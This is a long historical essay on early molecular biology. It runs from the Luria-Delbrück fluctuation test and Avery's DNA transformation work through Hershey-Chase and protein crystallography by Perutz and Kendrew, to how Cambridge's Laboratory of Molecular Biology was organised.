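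Joshua and Esther Lederberg gave a more direct demonstration in 1952 with replica plating. They pressed velvet onto a dish of bacteria that had never been exposed to phage, then onto several dishes that contained it. Resistant colonies appeared at the same positions on each phage dish, so the original dish must have had resistant bacteria there. By taking bacteria from those spots on the original and repeating the process, an experimenter could obtain a pure resistant strain although neither the bacteria nor their ancestors had ever been exposed to phage. Baltrus, Merrikh and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly a century of discoveries in bacterial genetics and their continuing impact*, note that Esther Lederberg received much less credit than her husband for their joint work.

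Luria's abandoned plan also worked eventually. Robbins reports that the chemostat, a device invented in 1949 that keeps bacteria growing indefinitely, let researchers watch the proportion of resistant bacteria in a culture rise.

### Cairns's challenge

These experiments proved that some mutations arise before they are useful, but as Cairns and colleagues pointed out in 1988, they did not prove that all mutations do. Phage kills a sensitive bacterium too quickly for it to respond with a useful mutation, particularly if resistance takes generations to appear. An experiment with phage therefore could not have detected such a response even if bacteria were capable of one.

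Cairns's group used a milder test, in which the bacteria starved but did not die. They spread *E. coli* that could not digest the sugar lactose on dishes where lactose was the only food, and a mutant that could digest it formed a colony. The colony counts looked like a mixture of the two distributions, with jackpots from mutations during earlier growth and a Poisson-like group from mutations on the dish. In one experiment there were about 20 colonies after two days and eight more each day after that. Adding the lactose one or three days late delayed the colonies by the same amount. Mutants resistant to the amino acid valine, which would have had no advantage on these dishes, did not accumulate. Cairns and colleagues suggested that cells might have ways of choosing which mutations occur.

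Most later researchers accepted the observations but not this explanation. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (2018) describes two alternatives. Starvation may raise the mutation rate generally, or some cells may acquire extra copies of the defective gene, which let them grow a little and give the right mutation more chances to occur. In both cases, mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. But the bacterium's circumstances affect how often it mutates, an effect that Luria and Delbrück's simple model left out.

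### What the 1943 data do not exclude

Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, reanalyzed the original counts with modern computers. They compared three models: mutation before exposure, resistance caused by the phage, and a mixture of both. For experiment 22, the model with only induced resistance failed by an enormous margin. The mixture fitted best with about one earlier mutation per culture and one induced survivor per nine cultures. But after a penalty for its extra parameter, the mixture was two to three times less probable than mutation alone.

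Odds of two or three to one favour mutation alone, but they are too weak to exclude some induced resistance. The test is also poor at detecting a small induced contribution, because a few extra survivors per hundred cultures make little difference to such a wide distribution. Experiment 23 gave no sign of induced survivors, but its largest families were too large for any of the three models. Holmes and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting model would produce data this unlikely less than once in 10,000 tries. They suspected contamination or some process that nobody had considered.

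Some bacteria do acquire heritable resistance from a phage attack. With the CRISPR-Cas defence system, a bacterium inserts a fragment of a phage's DNA into its own chromosome, uses it to recognise and cut that phage's DNA in later attacks, and passes the fragment on to its descendants. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's strain of *E. coli* happened to have no working CRISPR-Cas system. About half of bacteria are thought to have one, and the results would probably have been harder to interpret with such a strain.

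The choice of phage was lucky too, according to the biographical entry *Luria, Salvador Edward (Salvatore)*. A phage that could lie dormant would have made some of the bacteria it infected immune, and Luria might have concluded that resistance was acquired. But he and Delbrück checked their resistant strains for hidden phage and found none, so he would have had a warning from this check if the phage had been of that kind. They also limited their claim to the case they had studied, and wrote, "It remains to be seen whether or not this is the general rule."

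### How biologists use the test now

Most biologists who run a fluctuation test today assume that the mutations arose before selection and want to know their rate. Gillet-Markowska, Louvel and Fischer (2015), in *bz-rates*, call the test the standard way to measure mutation rates in microorganisms. Their web tool corrects for mutants that grow faster or slower than other cells, and for mutants that never form a colony on the dish. The laboratory work has changed less than the mathematics. For *Disruption of bacteriophage integration site promotes rapid diversification of multicellular traits* (2026), researchers grew *Bacillus subtilis* in wells of 0.2 millilitres, the same volume as in experiment 23, and spread the contents on dishes containing an antibiotic. They then used a computer to fit Lea and Coulson's distribution to the counts.

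The calculated mutation rate still depends on the assumptions. *Unbiased Estimation of Mutation Rates under Fluctuating Final Counts* (2014) shows that the usual calculations underestimate the rate if the cultures end up with different numbers of cells. Published rates at which tuberculosis bacteria and their relatives become resistant to various antibiotics range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹, but according to a 2017 correction to the same paper, it is doubtful that the true rates differ that much.

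Some researchers still use the test for its original purpose. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* (2022) examined whether starvation causes bacteria to duplicate genes they need, a possibility raised in the dispute over Cairns's results. The number of mutants varied far more between cultures than expected from a Poisson distribution, and replica plating also indicated that the duplications arose before the bacteria began to starve.

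## Why the evidence for DNA was slow to persuade

Luria and Delbrück had shown that bacteria mutate, but their experiment could not show what substance had changed. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, physicians who had worked together at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, published strong evidence that DNA carries a heritable trait from one bacterium to another. Many geneticists soon knew of the result, but at first few accepted that genes are made of DNA.

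### Griffith's mice

Pneumococci, which cause pneumonia, normally have a capsule of linked sugars that protects them from the body's immune cells. Bacteriologists sort the strains into numbered types by the sugars in their capsules. Some strains have lost the capsule and are harmless. Their colonies look rough, while colonies of bacteria with capsules look smooth.

In 1928 the British medical researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with a few live rough bacteria, derived from Type II, and many smooth Type III bacteria that he had killed with heat. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained live, smooth Type III bacteria. No Type III cells had survived the heating. The rough strain had not recovered its lost capsule either, because a strain that does so returns to its original type, in this case Type II. Through a process bacteriologists call transformation, the live bacteria had acquired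 the dead ones' ability to make a Type III capsule, and they passed it on to their descendants.

Avery had spent much of his career on the chemical differences between the types, and for months he refused to believe that one could turn into another. But a laboratory in Berlin and Avery's own colleagues confirmed Griffith's result, and by 1932 one of those colleagues could transform bacteria in a test tube with a filtered extract of dead cells. According to Olby's chapter *The Identity of the Transforming Substance*, bacteriologists at first supposed that a rough cell could still make several types of capsule, and that the dead cells only triggered the production of one rather than transferring a gene.

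### Isolating the substance

Avery's group described how they tested which parts of the extract were active in their 1944 paper, reprinted in Rockefeller University's *In Celebration of the 50th Anniversary* (1994). They added a sample to broth containing live rough bacteria and antibodies that make rough cells clump and sink. If no cells were transformed, the broth above the clumps stayed clear. Transformed cells did not clump, so they made the broth cloudy, and on a dish they grew into large, glistening colonies. The rough strain had never recovered a capsule by itself, even when the group tried to make it do so.

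To obtain the transforming substance, they grew up to 75 litres of Type III bacteria at a time and heated the collected cells to 65 °C. This killed the cells and inactivated a bacterial enzyme that would have destroyed the substance. They washed the dead cells and shook them with a bile salt to release their contents. Then they removed protein by shaking the extract with chloroform, digested the capsule sugars with an enzyme, and used chloroform again to remove that enzyme. Finally, they stirred in alcohol drop by drop. When there was nearly as much alcohol as solution, the active material came out as fibres that wound around the stirring rod. A 75-litre culture yielded only 10 to 25 milligrams.

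### Identifying it as DNA

Standard chemical tests for protein were negative, and the test for DNA was strongly positive. The group also measured the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus. Proteins contain plenty of nitrogen but usually little phosphorus, so any protein in a sample should raise the ratio. Four preparations gave values from 1.58 to 1.75, averaging 1.67, compared with a theoretical value of 1.69 for DNA. If a typical protein made up 5 per cent of a sample, the ratio would be about 1.79. The average therefore suggested that the samples contained little protein, but the values varied too much to exclude 2 or 3 per cent.

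In a high-speed centrifuge the material moved as a single sharp band, and the transforming activity moved with it. The group estimated the molecular weight at about 500,000, which corresponds to roughly 1,500 bases.

Tests with enzymes provided the most specific evidence. Trypsin and chymotrypsin, which digest protein, did not affect the transforming activity, and neither did ribonuclease, which digests RNA. The group could not try pepsin, another protein-digesting enzyme, because it works only in acid, which destroys the transforming substance. Nobody yet had a pure enzyme that digests DNA, so the group compared crude preparations from several sources, testing each on the transforming substance and on known DNA from animals.

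| Crude preparation | Phosphatase present | Esterase present | Broke down known DNA | Destroyed transforming activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog intestine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rabbit bone | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pig kidney | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-digested pneumococci | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog and rabbit serum | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Phosphatase and esterase, two other enzymes in these mixtures, could not explain the pattern. Only the preparations that broke down DNA destroyed the activity.

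The group then heated the serum to see whether a single enzyme both destroyed the transforming substance and broke down DNA. Half an hour at 60 °C stopped dog serum from doing either, but rabbit serum had to be heated to 65 °C. Esterase, by contrast, survived 60 °C in dog serum but not in rabbit serum, so rabbit enzymes were not generally more resistant to heat. Sodium fluoride also blocked both effects.

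Very small amounts of the purified material could transform bacteria. In one series, 0.01 micrograms did so in all four tubes, 0.003 micrograms in two, and 0.001 micrograms in none. The middle dose was about one part in 700 million of the broth, though Avery's group gave the figure as one in 600 million.

### The objections

The potency of such small doses also helped the critics, because a tiny impurity might be just as potent. Even if the material was 99.99 per cent DNA, a dose of 0.003 micrograms could still contain more than three million molecules of a protein with a molecular weight of 50,000. Stegenga (2011) reports in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* that the chemical tests could have missed as much as 5 per cent protein. Trypsin might also have failed to reach a protein surrounded by nucleic acid.

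Alfred Mirsky, a biochemist at the Rockefeller Institute who had supplied the animal DNA for the enzyme tests, pressed this objection hardest. In 1946 he wrote that nobody yet knew whether the transforming agent was nucleic acid alone or nucleic acid combined with protein. By then McCarty had purified an enzyme that digests DNA, and minute amounts of it permanently destroyed the agent's activity. This was much better evidence that transformation requires intact DNA, but it did not quite prove that DNA is sufficient, since a protein might have needed the DNA to protect it or carry it into the cell.

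Many biologists also could not see how DNA could specify anything, because they still accepted Phoebus Levene's tetranucleotide hypothesis. Chemists at first thought the whole molecule had just four units, one with each base. When they learned that DNA molecules are far larger, many supposed that the same four units repeated along the molecule's length. Such a molecule would be much the same in every species, like starch. Works in Progress quotes Delbrück as calling DNA "so stupid a substance".

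Even biologists who accepted the chemistry could doubt that the experiment showed anything about genes. Many were not sure that bacteria had genes, and the experiment concerned only one trait of one species. Theodosius Dobzhansky had suggested in 1941 that the transforming substance caused a specific mutation in the recipient, so it need not be a gene itself. Wendell Stanley had compared the substance to a virus.

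Avery's group left these interpretations open. They wrote that the activity might come from "minute amounts of some other substance" attached to the DNA. They concluded that if others confirmed their results, nucleic acids must have a specificity whose chemical basis was still unknown. Avery was bolder in private, writing to his brother Roy in May 1943 that the substance "sounds like a virus—may be a gene". The journal's editor, Peyton Rous, made the paper more cautious by having the group delete a quotation from the physiologist J. B. Leathes, who had speculated that nucleic acids might one day prove more important than proteins.

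### What Delbrück and Luria knew

Delbrück and Luria had heard about the work early. Delbrück said in 1978 that "we" had known of Avery's research for at least a couple of years before 1943. Luria visited Avery in the 1940s and cited the 1944 paper in 1946 and 1947.

Delbrück also remembered the identification of DNA as a "total shock and surprise". Stegenga doubts that Delbrück or his colleagues took it that way at the time, because their statements from the 1940s are so vague. Transformation was a major topic at the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor symposium, which Delbrück organised. Alfred Hershey described it there as the transmission of genetic material, but did not say whether that material was DNA or protein. Another speaker, Sol Spiegelman, referred to transformation with a "nucleoprotein", although Avery's group had reported finding no protein. The phage workers evidently thought the work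 was important, but they did not change their own experiments to follow it up.

### Hershey and Chase's blender

In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase asked which part of a phage enters the bacterium. Phage T2 consists almost entirely of protein and DNA. Only the protein contains sulphur, and nearly all the phosphorus is in the DNA. Hershey and Chase could therefore label the protein with radioactive sulphur or the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, and follow each separately.

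Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, described letting labelled phages attach to bacteria, then agitating the mixture in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever remained on the outside of the cells. They reported that this released 75 per cent of the sulphur but only 15 per cent of the phosphorus, and that the bacteria could still produce new phages. The new phages inherited less than 1 per cent of the labelled sulphur, but 30 per cent or more of the labelled phosphorus.

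The Hershey–Chase experiment was weaker than Avery's work as chemistry. A quarter of the sulphur stayed with the bacteria after blending, whereas Avery's critics were arguing about a few per cent of protein at most. The inheritance figures suggest that most of this sulphur belonged to phage coats still stuck to the cells, but they do not rule out a protein that enters the cell, does something essential and is then lost. Hershey and Chase also could not detect a protein without sulphur, and they acknowledged that they had not determined whether any sulphur-free material besides DNA enters the cell. The National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* describes the experiment as less carefully conceived and executed than Avery's, yet many scientists treated it as the final confirmation.

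Hershey and Chase were at least as cautious as Avery, so modesty cannot explain why he persuaded fewer people, though some of his admirers have suggested it does. Hershey and Chase concluded that the protein probably had no function in the growth of phages inside the cell and that the DNA had "some function", and they warned against drawing further chemical conclusions.

The timing helped Hershey and Chase more. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum had shown in 1946 that bacteria can recombine their genes. In 1951 Rollin Hotchkiss at the Rockefeller Institute reported that DNA could transfer drug resistance between pneumococci, so transformation was not limited to capsules. By 1952 Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, had found that the proportions of the bases differ between species, which ruled out the idea that all DNA repeats the same four-base unit. Hershey and Chase then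 reached the same conclusion as Avery by a different method, so an impurity that misled Avery's group would have been unlikely to mislead them too.

The phage group had further reasons to be impressed, since its members knew T2 well and trusted Hershey, one of the group's three leading figures. The experiment also addressed their central question of how one phage becomes a hundred. Avery had explained how a bacterium acquires one new trait, but a phage's DNA seemed to direct the production of entire new phages.

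### Was the discovery premature?

Stent gave the best-known explanation for the delay in 1972, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge. On this view, geneticists knew about Avery's discovery and even considered it important, but could not do much with it while they believed that DNA was monotonous. Stent said that he too had failed to see the discovery's significance when he joined Delbrück's group in 1948. As evidence, he cited a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics. Only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery's discovery, and that essayist doubted that the active substance was pure DNA. Muller's essay on the nature of the gene did not mention Avery or DNA.

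Muller was silent about the connection in 1950, but he had clearly set out the genetic implications in 1947, as Lederberg (1972) pointed out in *Reply to H. V. Wyatt*. The geneticist Sewall Wright had done so even earlier, writing in 1945 that the results suggested "chemical isolation and transfer of a gene".

Lederberg was answering Wyatt's argument that the 1944 paper was less well known than it should have been. Lederberg's own career is good evidence against that. As a medical student in 1945, he wrote in his diary of the "excruciating pleasure" of reading Avery, according to The Scientist's *'Unlimited in its Implications...'*. He then tried to transform the mould *Neurospora* with a DNA extract. The attempt failed but led him to a method of selecting rare mutants that had regained a lost ability, and he used the same approach to discover recombination in bacteria. When he and Tatum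 presented that discovery in 1946, the audience kept asking whether it was only another case of transformation. They later reported that an enzyme that destroys DNA had no effect on recombination, although it should have had one if loose DNA were passing between the cells.

Chargaff also acted on the discovery. He recalled that Avery had shown him where to look for "the first text of a new language", and that he decided to search for it. He wrote this long afterwards, but he did begin analysing the bases of DNA soon after the 1944 paper appeared. His response is a serious difficulty for Stent's theory, because Avery's result conflicted with the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which a chemist like Chargaff could test.

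Other scientists cited the 1944 paper more than 300 times between 1945 and 1954, although many of these citations came from Chargaff and people who had worked on transformation with Avery. Stegenga argues that the paper was famous but that most who mentioned it avoided saying what it proved. Avery's awards reflect the same divided opinion. The New York Academy of Medicine gave him a medal in 1944 for identifying the transforming principle, but the Royal Society's official reasons for awarding him the Copley Medal in 1945 mentioned only his work on immunity. The Nobel Committee considered the DNA work and decided to wait, and Avery died in 1955 without receiving a Nobel Prize.

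Stegenga argues that scientists had good reasons for doubt in 1944 and lost them one by one as new evidence arrived. His view is close to Stent's, but it allows for degrees of belief and better explains why Chargaff and Mirsky responded so differently to the same paper. It also fits Mirsky's later change of mind. He accepted the genetic role of DNA in print in 1956, and in 1968 he wrote that this role had been "conclusively shown" about 25 years earlier.

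Neither account fully explains the phage group's delay in accepting the evidence. Stent writes that chemists had overthrown the tetranucleotide hypothesis by 1950, so the main obstacle to connecting Avery's discovery with accepted knowledge had gone. Yet he describes an "immediate and dramatic" change only after Hershey and Chase's experiment two years later. The group's lack of interest in chemistry probably accounts for some of that delay. Stent's description also fits his own circle better than biology as a whole, since leading genetics textbooks still called genes proteins or nucleoproteins in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

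## Crystallographers at Cambridge and the laboratory they built

Avery's group, and later Hershey and Chase, identified the genetic material by its effects, but their experiments could not show how its atoms fit together. The only method that might show this for large biological molecules was X-ray diffraction, which came from physics. The researchers who took the method furthest worked in the physics department at Cambridge. They began with proteins, which in the 1930s they too believed to be the material of genes. Their leaders, Max Perutz and John Kendrew, had trained as chemists.

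### From a crystal to a pattern of spots

Neighbouring atoms in a molecule lie one or two ångströms apart (an ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Visible light has wavelengths thousands of times longer, so no ordinary microscope can resolve the atoms. X-rays have suitable wavelengths, but nobody could make a lens to focus them into an image.

In 1912 the German physicist Max von Laue predicted that a crystal would scatter X-rays as a finely ruled grating scatters light, because the same group of atoms repeats throughout the crystal. His colleagues confirmed this with a crystal of zinc sulphide (Strandberg, Dickerson and Rossmann, *50 Years of Protein Structure Analysis*, 2009). The scattered waves reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others, so a film behind the crystal records separate spots.

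Lawrence Bragg, a recent Cambridge graduate of 22, found a simple rule for the directions. He treated the crystal as a stack of parallel layers of atoms, each reflecting a little of the beam. A wave reflected from one layer travels slightly farther than a wave reflected from the layer above. The two reinforce each other if the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths:

*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

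Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. X-rays from a copper target have a wavelength of 1.54 Å. If a crystal of common salt deflects them by 31.7 degrees, *θ* is half of that, and its sine is 0.273. With *n* = 1, the spacing is then 1.54 / (2 × 0.273), or 2.82 Å. Smaller spacings produce larger angles, so the spots farthest from the centre of the film carry the finest detail.

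The positions of the spots give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their intensities depend on how the atoms are arranged inside it. To solve the structures of salt and several minerals, Bragg guessed the positions of the atoms, calculated how intense each spot should be, and adjusted the guess until the calculation matched the film. At 25 he shared the 1915 Nobel Prize in Physics with his father, William.

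### The phase problem

For larger molecules there are too many possible guesses, and crystallographers need a way to calculate the structure from the spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave in the density of electrons through the crystal. Adding up all the waves gives a map of the electrons, and therefore of the atoms:

*ρ*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (1/*V*) Σ |*F*| cos[2π(*hx* + *ky* + *lz*) − *α*]

The density at a point is *ρ*, and *V* is the volume of the repeating unit. The whole numbers *h*, *k* and *l* label a spot and fix the direction and wavelength of its wave. The amplitude |*F*| is proportional to the square root of the spot's intensity. The phase *α* gives the position of the wave's crests. A film records how strong the X-rays are but not when their crests arrive, so it supplies the amplitudes without the phases. Perutz (1962) wrote in *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin* that half the information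 needed for the image is missing.

Two waves of equal amplitude, one with a single crest in each repeating unit and the other with two, show how much this matters. If both have a crest at the start of the unit, their sum has one tall peak there. If the second wave shifts by half its own wavelength, the sum has two lower peaks, each about a fifth of the way in from an end. The first sum suggests one atom per unit and the second suggests two, yet both would produce the same spots.

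In the 1930s the crystallographer Lindo Patterson devised a map that does not require phases and shows the distances between atoms instead of their positions. A molecule of *N* atoms has *N*(*N* − 1) such distances, counting each in both directions. That is 90 for ten atoms and about 100 million for the 10,000 atoms of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. With so many distances, the peaks in a protein's map overlap.

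### From wool to haemoglobin

William Astbury and J. D. Bernal learned crystallography from Bragg's father in London and then turned to biological materials. Astbury studied fibres such as wool, and later DNA. The long molecules in a fibre lie side by side but not in strict order, so they give a few smeared spots. The spots reveal distances that repeat along the chain, but not the positions of individual atoms.

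Bernal, at Cambridge, wanted proper protein crystals. In 1934 a friend brought him crystals of the digestive enzyme pepsin from Uppsala. Like other protein crystals, they produced only a blur on X-ray film. Under a microscope, Bernal saw that they deteriorated once out of the liquid in which they had grown. He sealed one in a thin glass tube with some of the liquid, and this time the film was covered with sharp spots. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) had shown that protein molecules have a definite structure, at a time when many chemists thought they were shapeless.

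Perutz arrived from Vienna in 1936 to work with Bernal, knowing nothing about crystallography, and began studying haemoglobin the next year. When Bragg took over the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department, he was delighted with Perutz's photographs and found him a Rockefeller grant. But Chemistry World reports that Perutz had no students because dons advised graduates against "such a forlorn undertaking". In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Bragg recalled that success "seemed almost impossible" at the start, but that the potential reward was great enough to justify trying.

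Kendrew had just begun research on the speeds of chemical reactions when he left for wartime work on radar. He met Bernal in South-East Asia, heard about proteins, and joined Perutz soon after the war. In *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, Kendrew (1962) called his almost total ignorance of X-ray methods fortunate, because it kept him from realizing how far they fell short of what he needed.

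Perutz spent years measuring thousands of spots by eye to make a Patterson map, and proposed a structure for haemoglobin from it. According to Pietzsch, in *Cracking the phase problem*, Perutz presented the structure at a meeting in July 1951. His research student Francis Crick spoke next and explained why it had to be wrong and why the crystallographers' methods could not succeed. Bragg was furious. Perutz later admitted that he had suspected as much but could not face it. Crick allowed that one method might work, adding heavy atoms, which J. M. Robertson had done in Glasgow with small organic molecules.

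### How heavy atoms reveal the phases

Nearly every physicist thought a heavy atom would make no visible difference to a protein, according to The Scientist's *The Father of Us All*. Haemoglobin has roughly 5,000 atoms other than hydrogen, with about seven electrons each. If the waves scattered by these atoms all arrived in step, they would add up to the scattering of 35,000 electrons, and a mercury atom's 80 electrons would hardly matter.

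But the waves arrive out of step. In 1953 Perutz compared the diffracted X-rays with the incoming beam and found them surprisingly weak, because waves from the light atoms mostly cancel. The total of waves with random phases typically grows only as the square root of their number, so here it is 7 × √5,000, or about 500. Mercury's 80 could therefore raise the intensity of a spot by about a third or lower it by nearly as much.

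The mercury also had to attach without changing the protein's shape. That year Perutz received a paper by Austin Riggs, a biochemist at Harvard, who had found that haemoglobin still took up oxygen normally with mercury attached. Vernon Ingram, a chemist in the Cambridge group, prepared such a compound, and Perutz crystallised it and took a photograph. The spots lay in the same places as before, so the crystal had kept its form. But some were clearly stronger or weaker, and Perutz ran upstairs to fetch Bragg.

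A crystallographer has to locate the mercury atoms before working out a phase from the two photographs. The changes in intensity come from these few heavy atoms, so a Patterson map based on the changes has few enough peaks to interpret. The crystallographer can then use the atoms' positions to calculate their contribution to every spot, including the phase of that contribution.

Suppose that for one spot the protein alone gives an amplitude of 500, the protein with mercury gives 540, and the mercury contributes 80. The protein's wave and the mercury's wave add up to the combined wave, and the amplitudes must satisfy

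540² = 500² + 80² + 2 × 500 × 80 × cos *δ*

where *δ* is the difference in phase between the protein and the mercury. This gives cos *δ* = 0.44, so *δ* is 64 degrees. The protein's wave may be 64 degrees ahead of the mercury's or 64 degrees behind it, and the equation cannot decide between them. A second compound, with a heavy atom at a different place in the molecule, gives another pair of possible phases. Only one value should appear in both pairs, and that is the phase of the protein's wave. The crystallographer then repeats this for every spot.

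The phases of some spots are easier to find because the crystal's symmetry allows only two, 0 and 180 degrees, and one heavy-atom compound is enough to choose between them. Perutz, Ingram and David Green used these spots in 1954 to make a picture of haemoglobin flattened onto a plane, but so many atoms overlapped that it revealed almost nothing. A three-dimensional map needed several heavy-atom compounds and far more spots. Perutz had expected to finish within a year of the first mercury photograph, but it took him six years.

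### The first protein structures

Kendrew was the first to solve a protein's structure, having chosen an easier protein. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, is about a quarter the size of haemoglobin and consists of a single chain. After testing myoglobin from many species, he settled on the sperm whale's, which forms large, well-ordered crystals. Myoglobin lacks the chemical groups to which Ingram had attached mercury in haemoglobin, so Kendrew's team tried several hundred other substances before finding a few that worked.

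Making the detail twice as fine requires eight times as many spots, because they fill a sphere whose radius doubles. Kendrew therefore worked in stages. The first map, at a resolution of 6 Å, used 400 spots. The second, at 2 Å, was three times as fine and used nearly 10,000, close to the expected increase of about 27-fold. For the second map, the team had to measure about a quarter of a million marks on film, which Kendrew said he would not care to do again.

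| Date | Protein | Resolution | What the map showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Myoglobin | 6 Å | The path of most of the chain, and the disc-shaped haem group that holds the iron |
| 1959 | Myoglobin | 2 Å | The coils of the chain, and the identity of about two-thirds of the amino acids |
| 1959 | Haemoglobin | 5.5 Å | Four chains, each folded much like myoglobin, and four haem groups |
| Incomplete in late 1962 | Myoglobin | 1.4 Å | Many neighbouring atoms, just separated |

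Surprisingly, the myoglobin molecule was irregular and had no symmetry. Haemoglobin was more orderly, but its structure did not explain how it works. Perutz had expected its four iron atoms to be close together, because when one takes up oxygen the others take it up faster, but they were far apart. He then mapped human haemoglobin without oxygen and found two of the chains more than 7 Å farther apart than in horse haemoglobin with oxygen. The molecule apparently changes shape as it works, although in 1962 Perutz still had to assume that the difference was not due to species. He and Kendrew received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that year.

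### What came from physics

Physicists supplied the theory of diffraction, the mathematics of adding waves and much of the equipment. The unit's engineer, Tony Broad, built an X-ray tube ten times as powerful as any on sale. Cambridge's early electronic computers were just as important. One calculated the first myoglobin map in 70 minutes, and its successor took about 12 hours to calculate the second. Bragg had the authority to keep a project that seemed hopeless going inside a famous physics department. Crick, who had trained as a physicist, told Perutz bluntly that his method was failing.

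The decisive experiment depended at least as much on chemistry as on physics, since it required attaching mercury to a protein without damaging it, which Riggs and Ingram knew how to do. Allen Edmundson, a chemist in New York, worked out parts of myoglobin's amino acid sequence, and Kendrew's team compared them with the map to correct errors in both. In 1950 Bragg, Kendrew and Perutz tried to deduce how protein chains coil, but failed because they did not know that the bond between amino acids is flat and rigid. Linus Pauling, a chemist who did know this, published the correct coil, the alpha helix, in 1951. It makes up about three-quarters of myoglobin.

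Perutz also saw little value in the bold theorising that attracted Delbrück and Schrödinger. Kevles quotes him as saying that for the first 33 years of his research "imaginative guesswork proved useless". This was true of haemoglobin, but Pauling had found the alpha helix largely by informed guesswork.

### From a grant to a laboratory

In 1947 Perutz and Kendrew were about to run out of money. The Rockefeller Foundation thought the university should pay Perutz's salary, and the university took nine years to give him a lectureship. David Keilin, a biologist who had lent them bench space, suggested that Bragg approach the Medical Research Council, which distributes government money for medical research. *Inside the Nobel Prize factory* (Connor, 2002) describes how Bragg arranged the funding over lunch at a London club with the Council's head, Sir Edward Mellanby. The Council granted £2,550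 a year for five years, enough for the two men and two assistants.

Crick, Watson and Brenner joined this unit, which overflowed into a prefabricated hut outside the Cavendish. Perutz (1996), in *The Medical Research Council, Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, describes a Soviet delegation that asked to see the famous institute. When they saw the hut, they asked where he worked in winter. They also asked how he had planned his team, and were disappointed to hear that it had grown haphazardly.

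The Council agreed to a proper building after Kendrew's first map in 1957, and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) opened in 1962. It brought together the Cavendish group, Frederick Sanger's biochemists from elsewhere in Cambridge, and the physicist Aaron Klug's group from London. It had about 30 scientists on the Council's payroll and roughly as many students and visitors.

Perutz chose to be chairman of a small governing board instead of director, so he could continue his own research. The board met rarely and did not tell people what to work on. Perutz reported directly to Harold Himsworth, the Council's secretary. The Council gave the laboratory one yearly sum, so scientists did not have to apply for separate grants. The laboratory had large mechanical and electronic workshops, like a physics department, and an engineer to repair instruments on the spot. Scientists shared equipment,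 which saved money and made them talk to one another. Perutz believed that laboratories often fail because their scientists do not talk, so he built a canteen, which his wife Gisela ran for over 20 years. When building funds ran short, he proposed leaving the locks off the doors.

Much of this was still in place in 2002, when Connor found that the budget arrived as a block and most teams had three to five people. The deputy director, Hugh Pelham, said that large groups tend to follow a single line of thought.

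### Explaining the laboratory's success

In 2024 Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig published an analysis of the LMB in *Nature*. They studied its archive, including records of management meetings, and interviewed senior scientists inside and outside the laboratory. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) lists the practices they thought important. The LMB keeps teams small, promotes its own people, does not require a set number of papers for a permanent post, and judges a new technique partly by whether other groups in the building adopt it. It also reviews projects every five years and may end them. IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs* adds that managers give priority to equipment requested by several groups, which encourages groups to collaborate.

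Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024) quotes a claim from the *Nature* article: "None of these discoveries was serendipitous." The article's analysis cannot establish this, because it covers only one laboratory, chosen because 12 of its scientists had won Nobel Prizes. Laboratories that won none may have had the same features, such as small teams and a good canteen.

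Connor lists 13 Nobel awards to 12 people. Five of the awards, to Watson, Crick, Perutz, Kendrew and Sanger (for the first of his two), were for work done before the LMB opened, and Sanger did his outside the Cavendish unit. The LMB's organisation cannot have caused these successes, although the Cavendish unit already had some of the same features, including good workshops and freedom from supervision.

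The founders' own work would have fared especially badly under five-year reviews. When the first grant ran out in 1952, Perutz had worked on haemoglobin for 15 years and had no structure and no method likely to produce one. A strict reviewer would have stopped him then, a year before the mercury photograph. Perutz credited Himsworth with supporting the unit through many lean years. Historians seldom write about the projects that never succeed, but a funder equally patient with every struggling project will pay for many of them.

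Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, guarded against this better by including well-regarded organisations that had rarely made a major discovery. He and his colleagues studied about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, and identified major biomedical discoveries mainly by prizes. Only six organisations had made large numbers of them. The University of Cambridge was one, and the Rockefeller Institute, later Rockefeller University, had made the most. The less successful organisations tended to be large, with rigid departments and central control of research. The successful ones brought together people from a moderate range of fields who talked often, as at the LMB.

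This comparison makes it more likely that the LMB's habits mattered. But Hollingsworth's team already knew which organisations had succeeded when it judged qualities such as leadership and communication, which are hard to measure. The successful organisations may also have hired better scientists. For many years, Rockefeller let go 20 to 25 young scientists for each one it promoted to a permanent post. With selection that severe, an organisation might do well even if its scientists didn't talk to each other over lunch.

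Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, tried to separate the effects of talent and surroundings by following nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. Scientists take their talent with them, so a change in output after a move should reflect the institution. They attributed 50 to 60 per cent of the variation in output to institutions. Output rose when scientists moved to more productive institutions and fell when they moved to less productive ones. This is not conclusive, since scientists whose work is going well may attract better offers just before their output rises.

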